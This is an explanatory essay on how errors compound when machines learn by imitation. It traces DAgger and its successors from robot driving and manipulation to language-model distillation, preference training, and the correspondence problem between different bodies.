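In the third test, a program read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help read the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter always supplied, which is equivalent to cloning, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The best versions of SEARN, an earlier method for such problems, did about as well as DAgger. The gains were small, probably because a wrong guess did little damage. Only 26 of the program's 154 inputs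 described the previous letter, and the rest came from the image.

### When the expert is a person and the machine can break

The Mario planner could label 5,000 situations a round for 20 rounds. A human expert is slower, and the work is hard. Under DAgger, a person labelling the correct steering for a moving car turns a wheel that has no effect for most of the run. People normally steer by turning the wheel a little, watching how the car responds and adjusting. Without that feedback, they can easily turn too far or not far enough, and the learner then trains on bad labels.

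Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *HG-DAgger*, where HG stands for human-gated. The person watches the learner drive, takes full control when it seems to be heading for trouble, steers back to safety and hands back control. Only the person's actions while in control enter the dataset. These labels are better than DAgger's, but there are fewer of them and they come from a different set of situations. DAgger's guarantee requires labels for everything the learner encounters, but here the learner gets none for mistakes the person overlooks or for the seconds before a takeover, when the trouble began.

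A human gate protects the machine only while the person is paying attention. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger (2016) instead uses a second network, which learns to predict when the learner's action will be too far from the expert's and then hands control to the expert. But this network learns from the same limited data as the policy, so it may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where its predictions matter most. Menda and colleagues' EnsembleDAgger (2019) therefore trains several copies of the policy. The learner may act only if the copies roughly agree, which suggests that the situation is familiar, and if their average action is close to the expert's.

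Expert time is also scarce, especially when one person has to look after several robots. Chernova and Veloso had addressed this problem two years before DAgger, in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), which Ross and colleagues cite. Their robot acts on its own while it is confident and stops to request a demonstration when its confidence drops or the situation is unlike anything in its data. The teacher can also correct an action after watching it, because the robot can be confident and wrong.

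Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger (2021) sets its thresholds for requesting help to fit the share of the time that the supervisor is willing to help. It requests help when the situation is unfamiliar or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. A test for familiarity alone would not be enough, because a robot about to push a peg into a tight hole may have seen the same view many times and still be likely to miss.

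Sometimes nobody can answer queries during training, for instance because the demonstrations have to be complete before it starts. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random noise to the teacher's commands so that the recordings would include recoveries from the beginning. A 2025 proof by Zhang and colleagues later supported this approach. DART adjusts the noise to resemble the errors of a policy trained on the data so far, but noise imitates small slips better than consistent mistakes. For example, the cloned policy's Mario kept ending up standing against an obstacle, and a little random noise would probably not have left the expert's Mario there.

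### Corrections in today's robots

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, networks that first learn from images and text and then learn to output robot commands. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced its RT-2 model. These models learn mostly by behavioural cloning and share its usual weakness. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops them, writes in its post *π\*0.6* (2025) that it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time from demonstrations alone, but very hard to make it succeed every time, which the company blames on compounding errors.

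The π0.6 model controls a robot's arms with 50 commands a second, which it predicts in one-second chunks. The robot might carry out the first 20 commands in a chunk before the model predicts a new chunk from fresh camera images (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, *RL Token*, 2026).

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, added corrections and practice to demonstrations. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of a task and then had robots attempt it. The robots made some attempts without help, while in others an operator watched and took over by remote control when the robot went wrong, which they identify as a form of human-gated DAgger.

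Amin and colleagues did not expect corrections to be enough, because taking over disrupts the run, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. They contrast this with the theory of Ross and colleagues, in which the learner needs only an expert's labels.

The robots also learned from their own attempts, by reinforcement learning. People labeled each attempt a success or a failure, and a second network, called a value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Suppose it predicts 400 steps to go and, 50 steps later, predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions were 20 steps better than expected. If the robot instead spills the coffee beans and the prediction rises to 600, its actions were 250 steps worse than expected. An action is labeled good if this figure is above a threshold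 and bad otherwise, except that human corrections are always labeled good. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is at work, the label is always set to good.

This training more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. It also more than doubled the robot's hourly output on a laundry task with many kinds of clothing. Failures on both tasks fell by about half. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the mixed laundry.

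These gains came from combining corrections with reinforcement learning, and Amin and colleagues did not measure the effect of corrections alone. They did test practice without corrections, and on T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised throughput by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. For the longer task of assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice its original level after the second. Practice can evidently remove some mistakes without a teacher, but the box experiment does not show whether the corrections were necessary.

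The RL Token experiments focus on the few seconds of a job that need the most precision, such as fitting a screwdriver to a tiny screw. The large model stays fixed and proposes a short sequence of actions, which a small network adjusts. The small network learns by trial and error on the robot, and an operator can step in. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%.

*RL Token* also includes a DAgger baseline for plugging in a network cable, which fine-tunes the large model on the human corrections collected during training. The resulting model succeeded about as often as the version trained by reinforcement learning but gained much less speed, because it copied people and worked at their pace. The original model was already fairly reliable at this task, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how much corrections help a robot that usually fails.

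The difference in speed was large. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives these medians for the cable, converted here into seconds at 50 steps per second:

| Who inserts the cable | Median steps | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 228 | 4.6 seconds |
| Human operator, by remote control | 146 | 2.9 seconds |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 66 | 1.3 seconds |

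The robot trained for two hours and spent only 15 minutes of that time collecting data. Before training, it would approach the socket, back off and try again. Afterwards, if the plug did not go in at once, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it, a behavior nobody had demonstrated.

Predicting actions in chunks helped here by making it easier to work out which decisions led to success, a benefit that has little to do with compounding errors. The precise part of a job lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. If it decides ten steps at a time, it has to divide the credit among 25 to 100 decisions instead of hundreds. A version that chose single actions could not reliably match even the original model, but it also used a weaker image-processing network because the large model was too slow to run at every step.

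Errors still accumulated when the robot did the whole job, and a poor grip early on made the later steps harder. The training improved success on the complete screwdriver task by 40% and on fastening a zip tie by 60%, but overall success was lower than when the robot started just before the difficult part.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on good and bad demonstrations, human corrections, and earlier models' attempts, including failures. Labels record each attempt's speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. When the model is used, its instructions specify the top quality score and no mistakes. It was competitive with the separate π\*0.6 models on each of their tasks and got through more mixed laundry and boxes per hour. A version trained without the earlier models' attempts did worse on every one of these tasks.

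This is close to DAgger's pooled dataset, but the labels differ greatly. DAgger's expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, whereas many of these labels only mark an attempt as poor. The experiment also does not show how much the model learned from the failures, because the data left out included the specialist models' best runs, which the model could simply copy.

This still takes a lot of human work, since people have to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects the field to move reinforcement learning into simulation, where a robot's mistakes cannot break anything. For now, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a largely manual routine common to its partner companies: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the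 failures to decide what data to collect next. Almond, a robot maker, used it for four days to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly. The announcement gives no success rates.

In its 2025 post, Physical Intelligence described compounding errors as a bigger problem for machines that continually interact with their surroundings than for systems with a static output, such as language models. "Static output" describes a chatbot answering one question better than a model that writes a program, runs it and responds to the result.

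## Do language models suffer from compounding errors, and was the remedy adopted?

Even a single chatbot answer is a series of actions, because each token (a word or piece of a word) the model picks affects its later choices, much as a driver's steering determines the next view of the road. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token from the preceding part of a recorded answer, a practice known as teacher forcing, but in use it continues from text it has written itself. Language researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to text by others. If a model working through a sum wrongly writes that 17 × 6 is 112, its training offers little guidance on what should follow, because recorded answers seldom contain such mistakes, and even more rarely corrections of them.

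Mistakes are in some ways easier to recover from in writing than in driving. A mistake stays in the text, where the model can read it and correct it at any point, for example by writing "wait, that should be 102." Before fine-tuning, the model has also read a vast amount of text in which people lose track of what they were saying and correct one another. It is therefore hard to settle by argument how much harm exposure bias does.

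Early measurements disagreed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the text models wrote when continuing human-written openings and model-written ones. If errors compounded, the human openings should have led to much better text, but the difference was small and did not grow with length. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applied Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation learning and found that errors did accumulate, but that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal this. Both papers used models that are small by today's standards and studied open-ended text, where it is hard to say what counts as an error.

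### Early fixes in language processing

The remedy was meant for other problems as well as robotics from the start. The title of the 2011 DAgger paper includes "structured prediction", predicting outputs whose parts depend on one another, such as the letters of a word, and the paper tested DAgger on one such problem, handwriting recognition. For some language tasks, a computer can serve as DAgger's expert. In 2012 Goldberg and Nivre published a "dynamic oracle" for programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence step by step, which works out the best next step even after the program has made a mistake.

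No such oracle exists for free text, and the best-known early fix, *scheduled sampling*, did not use one. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed it in 2015. At each position during training, the model receives at random either the correct previous word or its own guess, and the share of guesses rises as training goes on. The target, however, remains the next word of the reference text. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has replaced "took" with "went", it still learns to write "a" next, which gives "I went a", whereas DAgger's expert would have supplied "for". Huszár pointed out in the same year that this objective can lead to the wrong model even with unlimited data.

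Also in 2015, Ranzato and colleagues, who coined the term "exposure bias", had the model write whole sentences and trained it by reinforcement learning on a score for each one. This method doesn't need a correct next word for every situation, but a single score for a sentence gives little information about which word made it worse.

### Are models that write one token at a time doomed?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more sweeping argument. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, considers the probability ε that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

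P(correct) = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer falls below half after 69 tokens. With a rate of 0.1%, this takes 693 tokens. LeCun concludes in his slides that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

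The quadratic bound for cloned policies covers the worst case, in which one mistake spoils everything after it. LeCun assumes in his formula that this always happens.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that errors are never repaired. The first is false for most text. Writing "so" instead of "therefore" does no harm, but a wrong digit can ruin a calculation. If only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can ruin it, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is correct about 60% of the time. Applying the formula to all 1,000 tokens gives about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a correct answer. Counting only the critical tokens greatly raises the estimated accuracy, but it still declines exponentially with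 length because longer answers usually contain more of them.

If a model can recover from errors, its chance of being on course need not fall toward zero as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on course and off course. If an answer on course goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and one off course recovers with probability r, the chance of being on course settles at r/(ε + r). With ε at 1% and r at 10%, this is about 91%, however long the text gets. The discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, on the forum LessWrong, includes an everyday example of recovery, in which a model reasons its way to a wrong answer, detects the error, and revises the answer. A program that checks each step, such as the proof checker Lean, can also make the model retry when a step fails.

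Miranda proposes to test which curve fits real systems but reports no results. The two-state model also describes only whether the work is on course at a given moment. That is enough if only the final answer matters, but it is less reassuring for an agent, a language model that takes actions such as running programs, because the agent may delete a file before it detects its mistake.

A constant error rate, ε, is also an assumption. Under the conditions Foster and colleagues set for a predictable teacher, more demonstrations make a clone less likely to go wrong anywhere in a run, however long it is. The mathematics of imitation therefore does not imply that ε is fixed or that the chance of error depends only on a run's length.

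Even on LeCun's assumptions, small improvements go a long way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the task that the model finishes half the time ten times longer.

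Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluator METR showing that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. In their own test, described below, OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out 2,176 additions in one go with at least 80% success. If LeCun's assumptions held, that would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, each of which involves several tokens. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still write one token at a time, but developers have changed how they train the agents and what the agents can check their work against. This is a smaller redesign than LeCun thought necessary.

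### Models that read their own mistakes

A mistake may still do harm once it is in the text. Sinha and colleagues designed a task simple enough to isolate its effect. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all the information the model needed was in the text. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

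Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. The two possible reasons were that the text was getting longer, which is known to hurt performance, and that it contained more and more of the model's own errors.

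To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlling the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models they tried, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models coped better with long histories but no better with errors in them.

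Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right result instead of a plausible continuation, or they may have ignored their earlier answers, which their reasoning seldom mentioned. The second explanation is less reassuring for tasks that depend on earlier steps. Asking models to check their earlier totals did not solve the problem, because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the last few turns helped, but an agent can only do this if it doesn't need the older material.

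Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). These percentages depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

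*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer measurement outside arithmetic. It studied a small model that collects documents for questions that need several pieces of evidence. The model adds each document it finds to its query and searches again, so a wrong document affects every later search. In training, the documents already in the query were always correct. On questions that needed four documents, the query already contained a wrong one 70% of the time at the third step and 89% at the fourth. The model found a missing document 67% of the time when the query had no wrong documents and 28% of the time when it did. Some of that gap arose because harder questions lead to wrong documents more often. When the researchers deleted the wrong documents from the same queries, success rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the wrong documents alone had cut the model's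 success rate by about a third.

Their remedy was DAgger, which they credit. The model searches, and each situation it reaches is labeled with the earliest correct document still missing. These labels need no new annotation, because the training set already lists the correct documents. The retrained model recovered from its mistakes far more often and did about as well as before when its history contained no mistakes. Qiu and colleagues then tested which part of the procedure mattered. Inserting random wrong documents into correct histories gave about half of the improvement. Collecting the model's real mistakes once gave only slightly more, and the rest came from collecting them again as the model changed. At least for this task, the results support DAgger's repeated rounds over adding noise once.

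### DAgger with a language model as the expert

Most language tasks have no list of correct next steps, but a stronger language model can stand in for one. Training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one is known as *distillation*. In its ordinary form it is behavioural cloning: the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the small versions of its R1 model this way in 2025, on about 800,000 examples. *On-policy distillation* has the student do the writing:

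1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and works out, at each position, how probable it would have considered each possible next token.
3. The computer compares the two models' probabilities and calculates a loss for every token.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the loss.
5. The student, now slightly different, writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Let c stand for the prompt and the text up to some point, and y for the token that the student wrote next. Let π be the student's probability for that token and q the teacher's. The simplest loss is

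log π(y | c) − log q(y | c).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.06, the loss is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the loss is about −0.4, and training makes the token more likely. The average loss over everything the student might have written next is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It mainly penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not. Ordinary distillation uses the forward version, which penalizes the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write, and a small model may not have the capacity to cover it all.

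In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three options for the loss. A loss based only on the token the student generated takes little compute but is noisy. A sum over the whole vocabulary is exact but takes a lot of compute, so many developers compromise by using only the few most probable tokens.

The student is in control throughout, as in DAgger's simplest version after the first round. Unlike in DAgger, the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities instead of one correct action, and the usual procedure discards old answers instead of keeping all the data.

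*Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) traces on-policy distillation to ImitKD, a 2020 method by Lin and colleagues that was inspired by DAgger and trained on a mixture of fixed and student-written text. In 2023 Agarwal and colleagues generalised this to training entirely on the student's text, also crediting Ross and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues published a related method called MiniLLM. Distillation therefore adopted DAgger's remedy, although ImitKD came nine years after DAgger and the practice took longer to become common. The delay was probably due to the human labour required. A person who wrote a sample answer once would have had to finish thousands of half-written bad ones, whereas a large language model can grade them in a single pass.

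Developers adopted on-policy distillation because it saved computing. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's researchers started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary distillation. On-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. The company Thinking Machines Lab, which named DAgger as a forerunner of the method, estimated in an October 2025 post that it needed nine to thirty times less computing than further ordinary distillation to reach the same score. Xiaomi used it to train MiMo-V2-Flash from several specialist teachers, and in 2026 Wu and colleagues described it as a core stage in building reasoning models.

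Independent experiments show similar gains in accuracy. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the average score of a student model with 4 billion parameters rose from 38.9% to 55.3% on five mathematics and programming tests, compared with 68.7% for its teacher. Most of the improvement came in the first ten training steps.

### When the teacher is lost too

DAgger's expert can't give a useful label once the car is in the ditch. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* measured the equivalent problem for text by having the teacher continue answers that the student had begun. When the student had written only a short opening, the teacher usually reached a correct result more often than the student did. As the student's portion grew longer, the teacher's success rate fell toward the student's.

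The labels therefore became less useful later in each answer. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. When the researchers gave less weight to text where the student had drifted further, the 4-billion-parameter model's final score on the 2025 AIME rose from 48.0% to 49.7%. The gain was larger early in training, at 6.9 points after ten steps, so the weighting mostly sped up learning.

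Wu and colleagues prevent the drift instead. If the student writes a token that is not among the teacher's most probable choices, the teacher replaces it and keeps writing until it produces a token the student might plausibly have written. The student then resumes. This resembles the takeovers in HG-DAgger, with a calculation in place of the human's judgement. The resulting student scored 3.28 percentage points higher on average than one trained by ordinary on-policy distillation, and overtook it after 60 training steps instead of 279.

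Other failures come from the loss. The compromise that uses only the teacher's most probable tokens usually rescales both models' probabilities so that those tokens add up to one. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, showed that this can hide a large difference between the models. Suppose the teacher considers only two tokens, at 60% and 40%, and the student gives them 6% and 4% and puts the other 90% on nonsense. After rescaling, both models give the two tokens 60% and 40%, so the loss is zero. In one of their experiments, the student's writing became steadily more random, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems ended at 68.8%, against 74.6% with the simple one-token loss. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, dropped to 23%. Adding a term for the total probability of all the other tokens prevented the collapse and raised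 the mathematics score to 77.9%.

Training on the student's text does not always beat cloning. In one comparison, Jang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 33.4% to 35.1% but lowered the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 26.8% to 22.9%. They attribute such drops to early training, when a weak student writes text so poor that the teacher's response to it is unreliable.

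### Actions whose quality shows only later

With agents, a bad action also changes what the agent sees next. On-policy distillation makes the action less likely in future, but the agent still carries it out and spends the rest of the attempt dealing with the result. In *UOPD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single correction could help. Their student completed about 14% of household tasks in ALFWorld by itself. Without any further training of the student, success rose to 16% when the teacher replaced one action at a random point, and to 26% when it replaced one to which it assigned a low probability. In the training method they built on this, the teacher intervenes most often at the start and less as the student improves. They link the method to DAgger, HG-DAgger and later robotics work on when a machine should ask for help.

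Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* that plain DAgger does not suit agents. DAgger requires the expert to give the right action at every step, which assumes that the expert can judge each situation as it arises. A driver can see that the car is too far left, but an expert supervising an agent may not know whether a web search was a good idea until the results come back or the final answer turns out to be wrong. DAgger also treats every action the expert gives as correct, but a language model acting as the teacher makes mistakes.

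In their method, SCoRe, the student therefore finishes the whole attempt first. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole attempt, finds the earliest mistake and replaces only that step. The student continues from there, and the teacher may step in again, up to five times. Only attempts that end in success enter the training data, which filters out most of the teacher's bad corrections. The student first trains on these attempts by supervised learning. It then trains by reinforcement learning, starting just before its original mistake so that fewer steps remain before the attempt succeeds or fails.

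| Training | Mathematics and factual questions (7-billion-parameter student) | Web research (8-billion-parameter student) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's attempts | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Supervised learning on corrected attempts | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| The teacher (72 billion parameters) | 51.1 | 27.3 |

Some of the scores are averages over eight tests and others over four. With the same number of training tasks, corrections alone improved on cloning by about three points, and practice produced the larger gain. The results from the espresso-making robots had not separated the effect of corrections from that of practice.

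Lyu and colleagues also offer a proof that the student's errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. It assumes that whenever the student agrees with the teacher, its loss at that step is no greater than the teacher's would have been on the teacher's own path. This assumption ignores the lasting damage from earlier mistakes, which DAgger's guarantee accounts for. Their practical objection is stronger than their theorem, but it depends on the task. Qiu and colleagues could use DAgger almost unchanged because the right next document was always known. SCoRe keeps DAgger's main idea, that training data should come from situations the learner itself reached, but lets the expert use hindsight.

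### Fixed or fresh comparisons

The same choice arises when models learn from human judgements of which answer is better. In RLHF, the model learns from answers it has just written, which reflect its current behaviour. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses neither a reward model nor new answers. It takes a fixed set of comparisons and makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both likelihoods against those of the starting model. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, and it quickly became popular. But its loss includes only the recorded answers, often written by other models, so nobody judges what the model itself writes as training changes its behaviour.

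Training on answers the model writes during training has generally worked better than training on a fixed set. Guo and colleagues (2024) kept DPO's loss but had the model write new pairs of answers during training and another language model choose between them. Human raters preferred the results to those of the fixed version. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also found a clear advantage for fresh data when they compared models that had moved equally far from their starting point. The models trained on fixed data were better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones, which resembles a behavioral clone that predicts the recorded driving well but drives badly.

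The advantage can be small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning method commonly used in RLHF. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving some scores by up to 8 points.

Song, Swamy and colleagues, including Drew Bagnell, one of DAgger's inventors, proved in 2024 that DPO is guaranteed to find the best model only if its comparisons cover every kind of answer the model might write. Methods that use fresh answers need much less coverage. DPO's loss covers only answers in the data, so training can accidentally make other answers more likely. A method that samples from the model will detect this drift and can penalise it. The group added such a penalty to DPO, which required new text but no new human judgements. This version did better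 than DPO alone.

A second paper with Bagnell, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), warns against equating this with DAgger. DAgger's expert adds knowledge in every round, whereas a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons adds no information about people's wishes beyond what was in that set, however many new answers it scores. Yet fresh answers still helped when the researchers trained models to summarise posts. The explanation with the most support was that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so a model that has learned to judge summaries can guide the search for a model that writes them well. The advantage disappeared when the researchers asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

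There was therefore no single moment when developers of preference training adopted or ignored the robotics lesson. RLHF used fresh answers from the start because reinforcement learning requires them. Developers who then switched to plain DPO gave up a known safeguard, and the comparisons show worse performance, so this counts as neglect by the test of reported harm. The neglect was mild, since Ivison and colleagues' figures show a loss of a point or two on most tasks, in return for training that is much simpler to run.

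## What if the teacher and the learner have different bodies?

DAgger supplies the action that the teacher would have taken, which helps only if the learner can take it too. A program can do so when it controls the same steering wheel as the person teaching it. But a robot's arm usually has different proportions and joints from a person's, and motors instead of muscles, so a recording of the person's movement doesn't determine how the robot should move. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*.

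Suppose that a teacher pushes a cup across a table. Her upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long. As her elbow opens from 60 to about 113 degrees, her hand pushes the cup from 30 cm to 50 cm away from her shoulder. The robot has an arm of the same shape, but its two segments are only 20 cm long. If both segments have length L and the elbow is open by an angle β, the hand is 2L × sin(β/2) from the shoulder. "The same action" can then mean any of the following:

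| What the robot copies | Elbow angle | Distance of hand from shoulder | Where the cup ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 60° to 113° | 20 to 33 cm | 33 cm |
| Path of the hand | 97° to 180° | 30 to 40 cm, the limit of its reach | 40 cm |
| Effect on the cup | Whatever works | Whatever works | 50 cm |

If the robot copies the angles, the movement looks right but pushes the cup only 3 cm. When it copies the path instead, its arm reaches full stretch and stops 10 cm short. The robot could get the cup to the right place by shoving it and letting it slide the rest of the way, but the teacher never did that, and she probably wouldn't want the robot to do it with a full cup.

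### What counts as a match

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, gave the problem its standard definition. The learner watches a teacher pass through a series of subgoals. It then has to find actions for its own body that lead from a matching start through matching subgoals. A correspondence consists of a set Φ of pairs of states that count as matching and a set Ψ of pairs of action sequences that count as matching. The two must fit together:

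if (x, y) is in Φ and (s, t) is in Ψ, then (xs, yt) is in Φ.

Here xs is the state that results when one agent carries out the actions s from state x, and yt is the state that results when the other agent carries out the actions t from state y. Matching actions from matching states must lead to matching states. The cup example breaks this rule if states match when the cups are in the same place and actions match when the joints turn by the same amount. Both cups start at 30 cm, but one ends at 50 cm and the other at 33 cm. The definition uses sequences of actions because the learner may need several movements to match one of the teacher's.

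Many correspondences satisfy the rule, so the learner also needs a measure of how good a match is. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide the behaviour into k steps, measure an error d at each step, and add up the errors. The learner mimics movements if d leaves out states, and reproduces results by any means available if d leaves out actions. With k = 1, only the final result matters.

Even when the teacher and learner have similar bodies, the learner can copy a movement in more than one way. If a teacher facing you raises her left arm, you might raise your left arm or, as in a mirror, your right. In experiments, dolphins imitating people used their tails to match the person's legs. This seems sensible, but a human observer judged that the two corresponded.

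*Do as I Do*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, describes a simulation in which the choice of measure changed how an imitator moved. A three-jointed arm folded itself up anticlockwise while arms of the same total length, some with a different number of joints, tried to copy it. Each imitator made random changes of up to ten degrees per joint, scored them by the distance between its tip and the teacher's, and kept a library of the best matches. Imitators with three and four joints did about equally well, and one with two joints did somewhat worse. When the researchers scored only the final position, an imitator unexpectedly folded clockwise. This did no harm in an empty simulated space, but a real arm might have hit something on that side.

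Billard and colleagues call such a measure a *metric of imitation* and treat it as a statement, in numbers, of what the user intended. For the cup, a simple one would be

cost = w₁ × (difference in joint angles)² + w₂ × (difference in hand path)² + w₃ × (difference in the cup's final position)².

A dance teacher would give most of the weight to w₁ and a waiter to w₃. A robot can infer the weights from what stays constant across demonstrations, as with the chess queen, but what stays constant depends on how the engineer describes the movement. Chernova and Thomaz point out that recordings of a person picking up an object from different places may have little in common until the engineer expresses them relative to the object. The amount of variation can also indicate how much precision a task needs. *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* (Calinon, 2019) gives the example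 of dropping a bouillon cube into a pot, which takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. However, if the teacher always uses her right hand, the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether that matters.

### The pendulum

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) tested what a robot should learn from a demonstration when its arm differs from the teacher's. A person showed a human-like robot arm how to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright. This was a physical version of a task Schaal had simulated, except that a moving hand swung the pendulum instead of a motor.

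Copying the motion of the person's hand did not work. The task leaves little room for error. A pendulum needs a fixed amount of energy to swing from the bottom to the top, and all of it comes from the hand. If a slightly inaccurate copy delivers 10% too little energy, the pendulum stops about 37 degrees short of upright and falls back. The person could also watch the pendulum and adjust, which a recorded motion cannot do.

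Atkeson and Schaal instead had the robot learn a reward function and a model of the task. The reward function, taken from the demonstration, expressed what the person was trying to achieve. The model predicted how the pendulum would respond to a movement of the hand. A planning program used both to compute a policy suited to the robot, and the robot succeeded within a few trials.

Schaal's companion experiment on pole balancing helps explain why this kind of knowledge carries over from one body to another. He described the pole with an equation that can be written as

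θ″ = (g sin θ − u cos θ)/l,

where θ is the pole's tilt from upright, θ″ the acceleration of that tilt, l the pole's length, g the strength of gravity and u the sideways acceleration of the hand. The equation contains nothing about elbows or shoulders, so it holds whoever is holding the pole. The robot still had to work out how to move its own hand, and its arm did not carry out commands exactly. A model based on the commands turned out to be unreliable, so Schaal used the hand's actual acceleration, as seen by the cameras. The robot could then learn from anyone in the laboratory, with a variety of poles.

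The pendulum experiment worked both with an equation of fixed form that had a few unknown numbers and with a model that fitted the data more freely. Neither was perfect, and more data can't correct for something the equation leaves out. Atkeson and Schaal therefore added a component that adjusted the robot's behaviour directly from its results, without using the model. For instance, if the pendulum kept stopping short, the robot could learn to aim a little past upright without identifying the cause.

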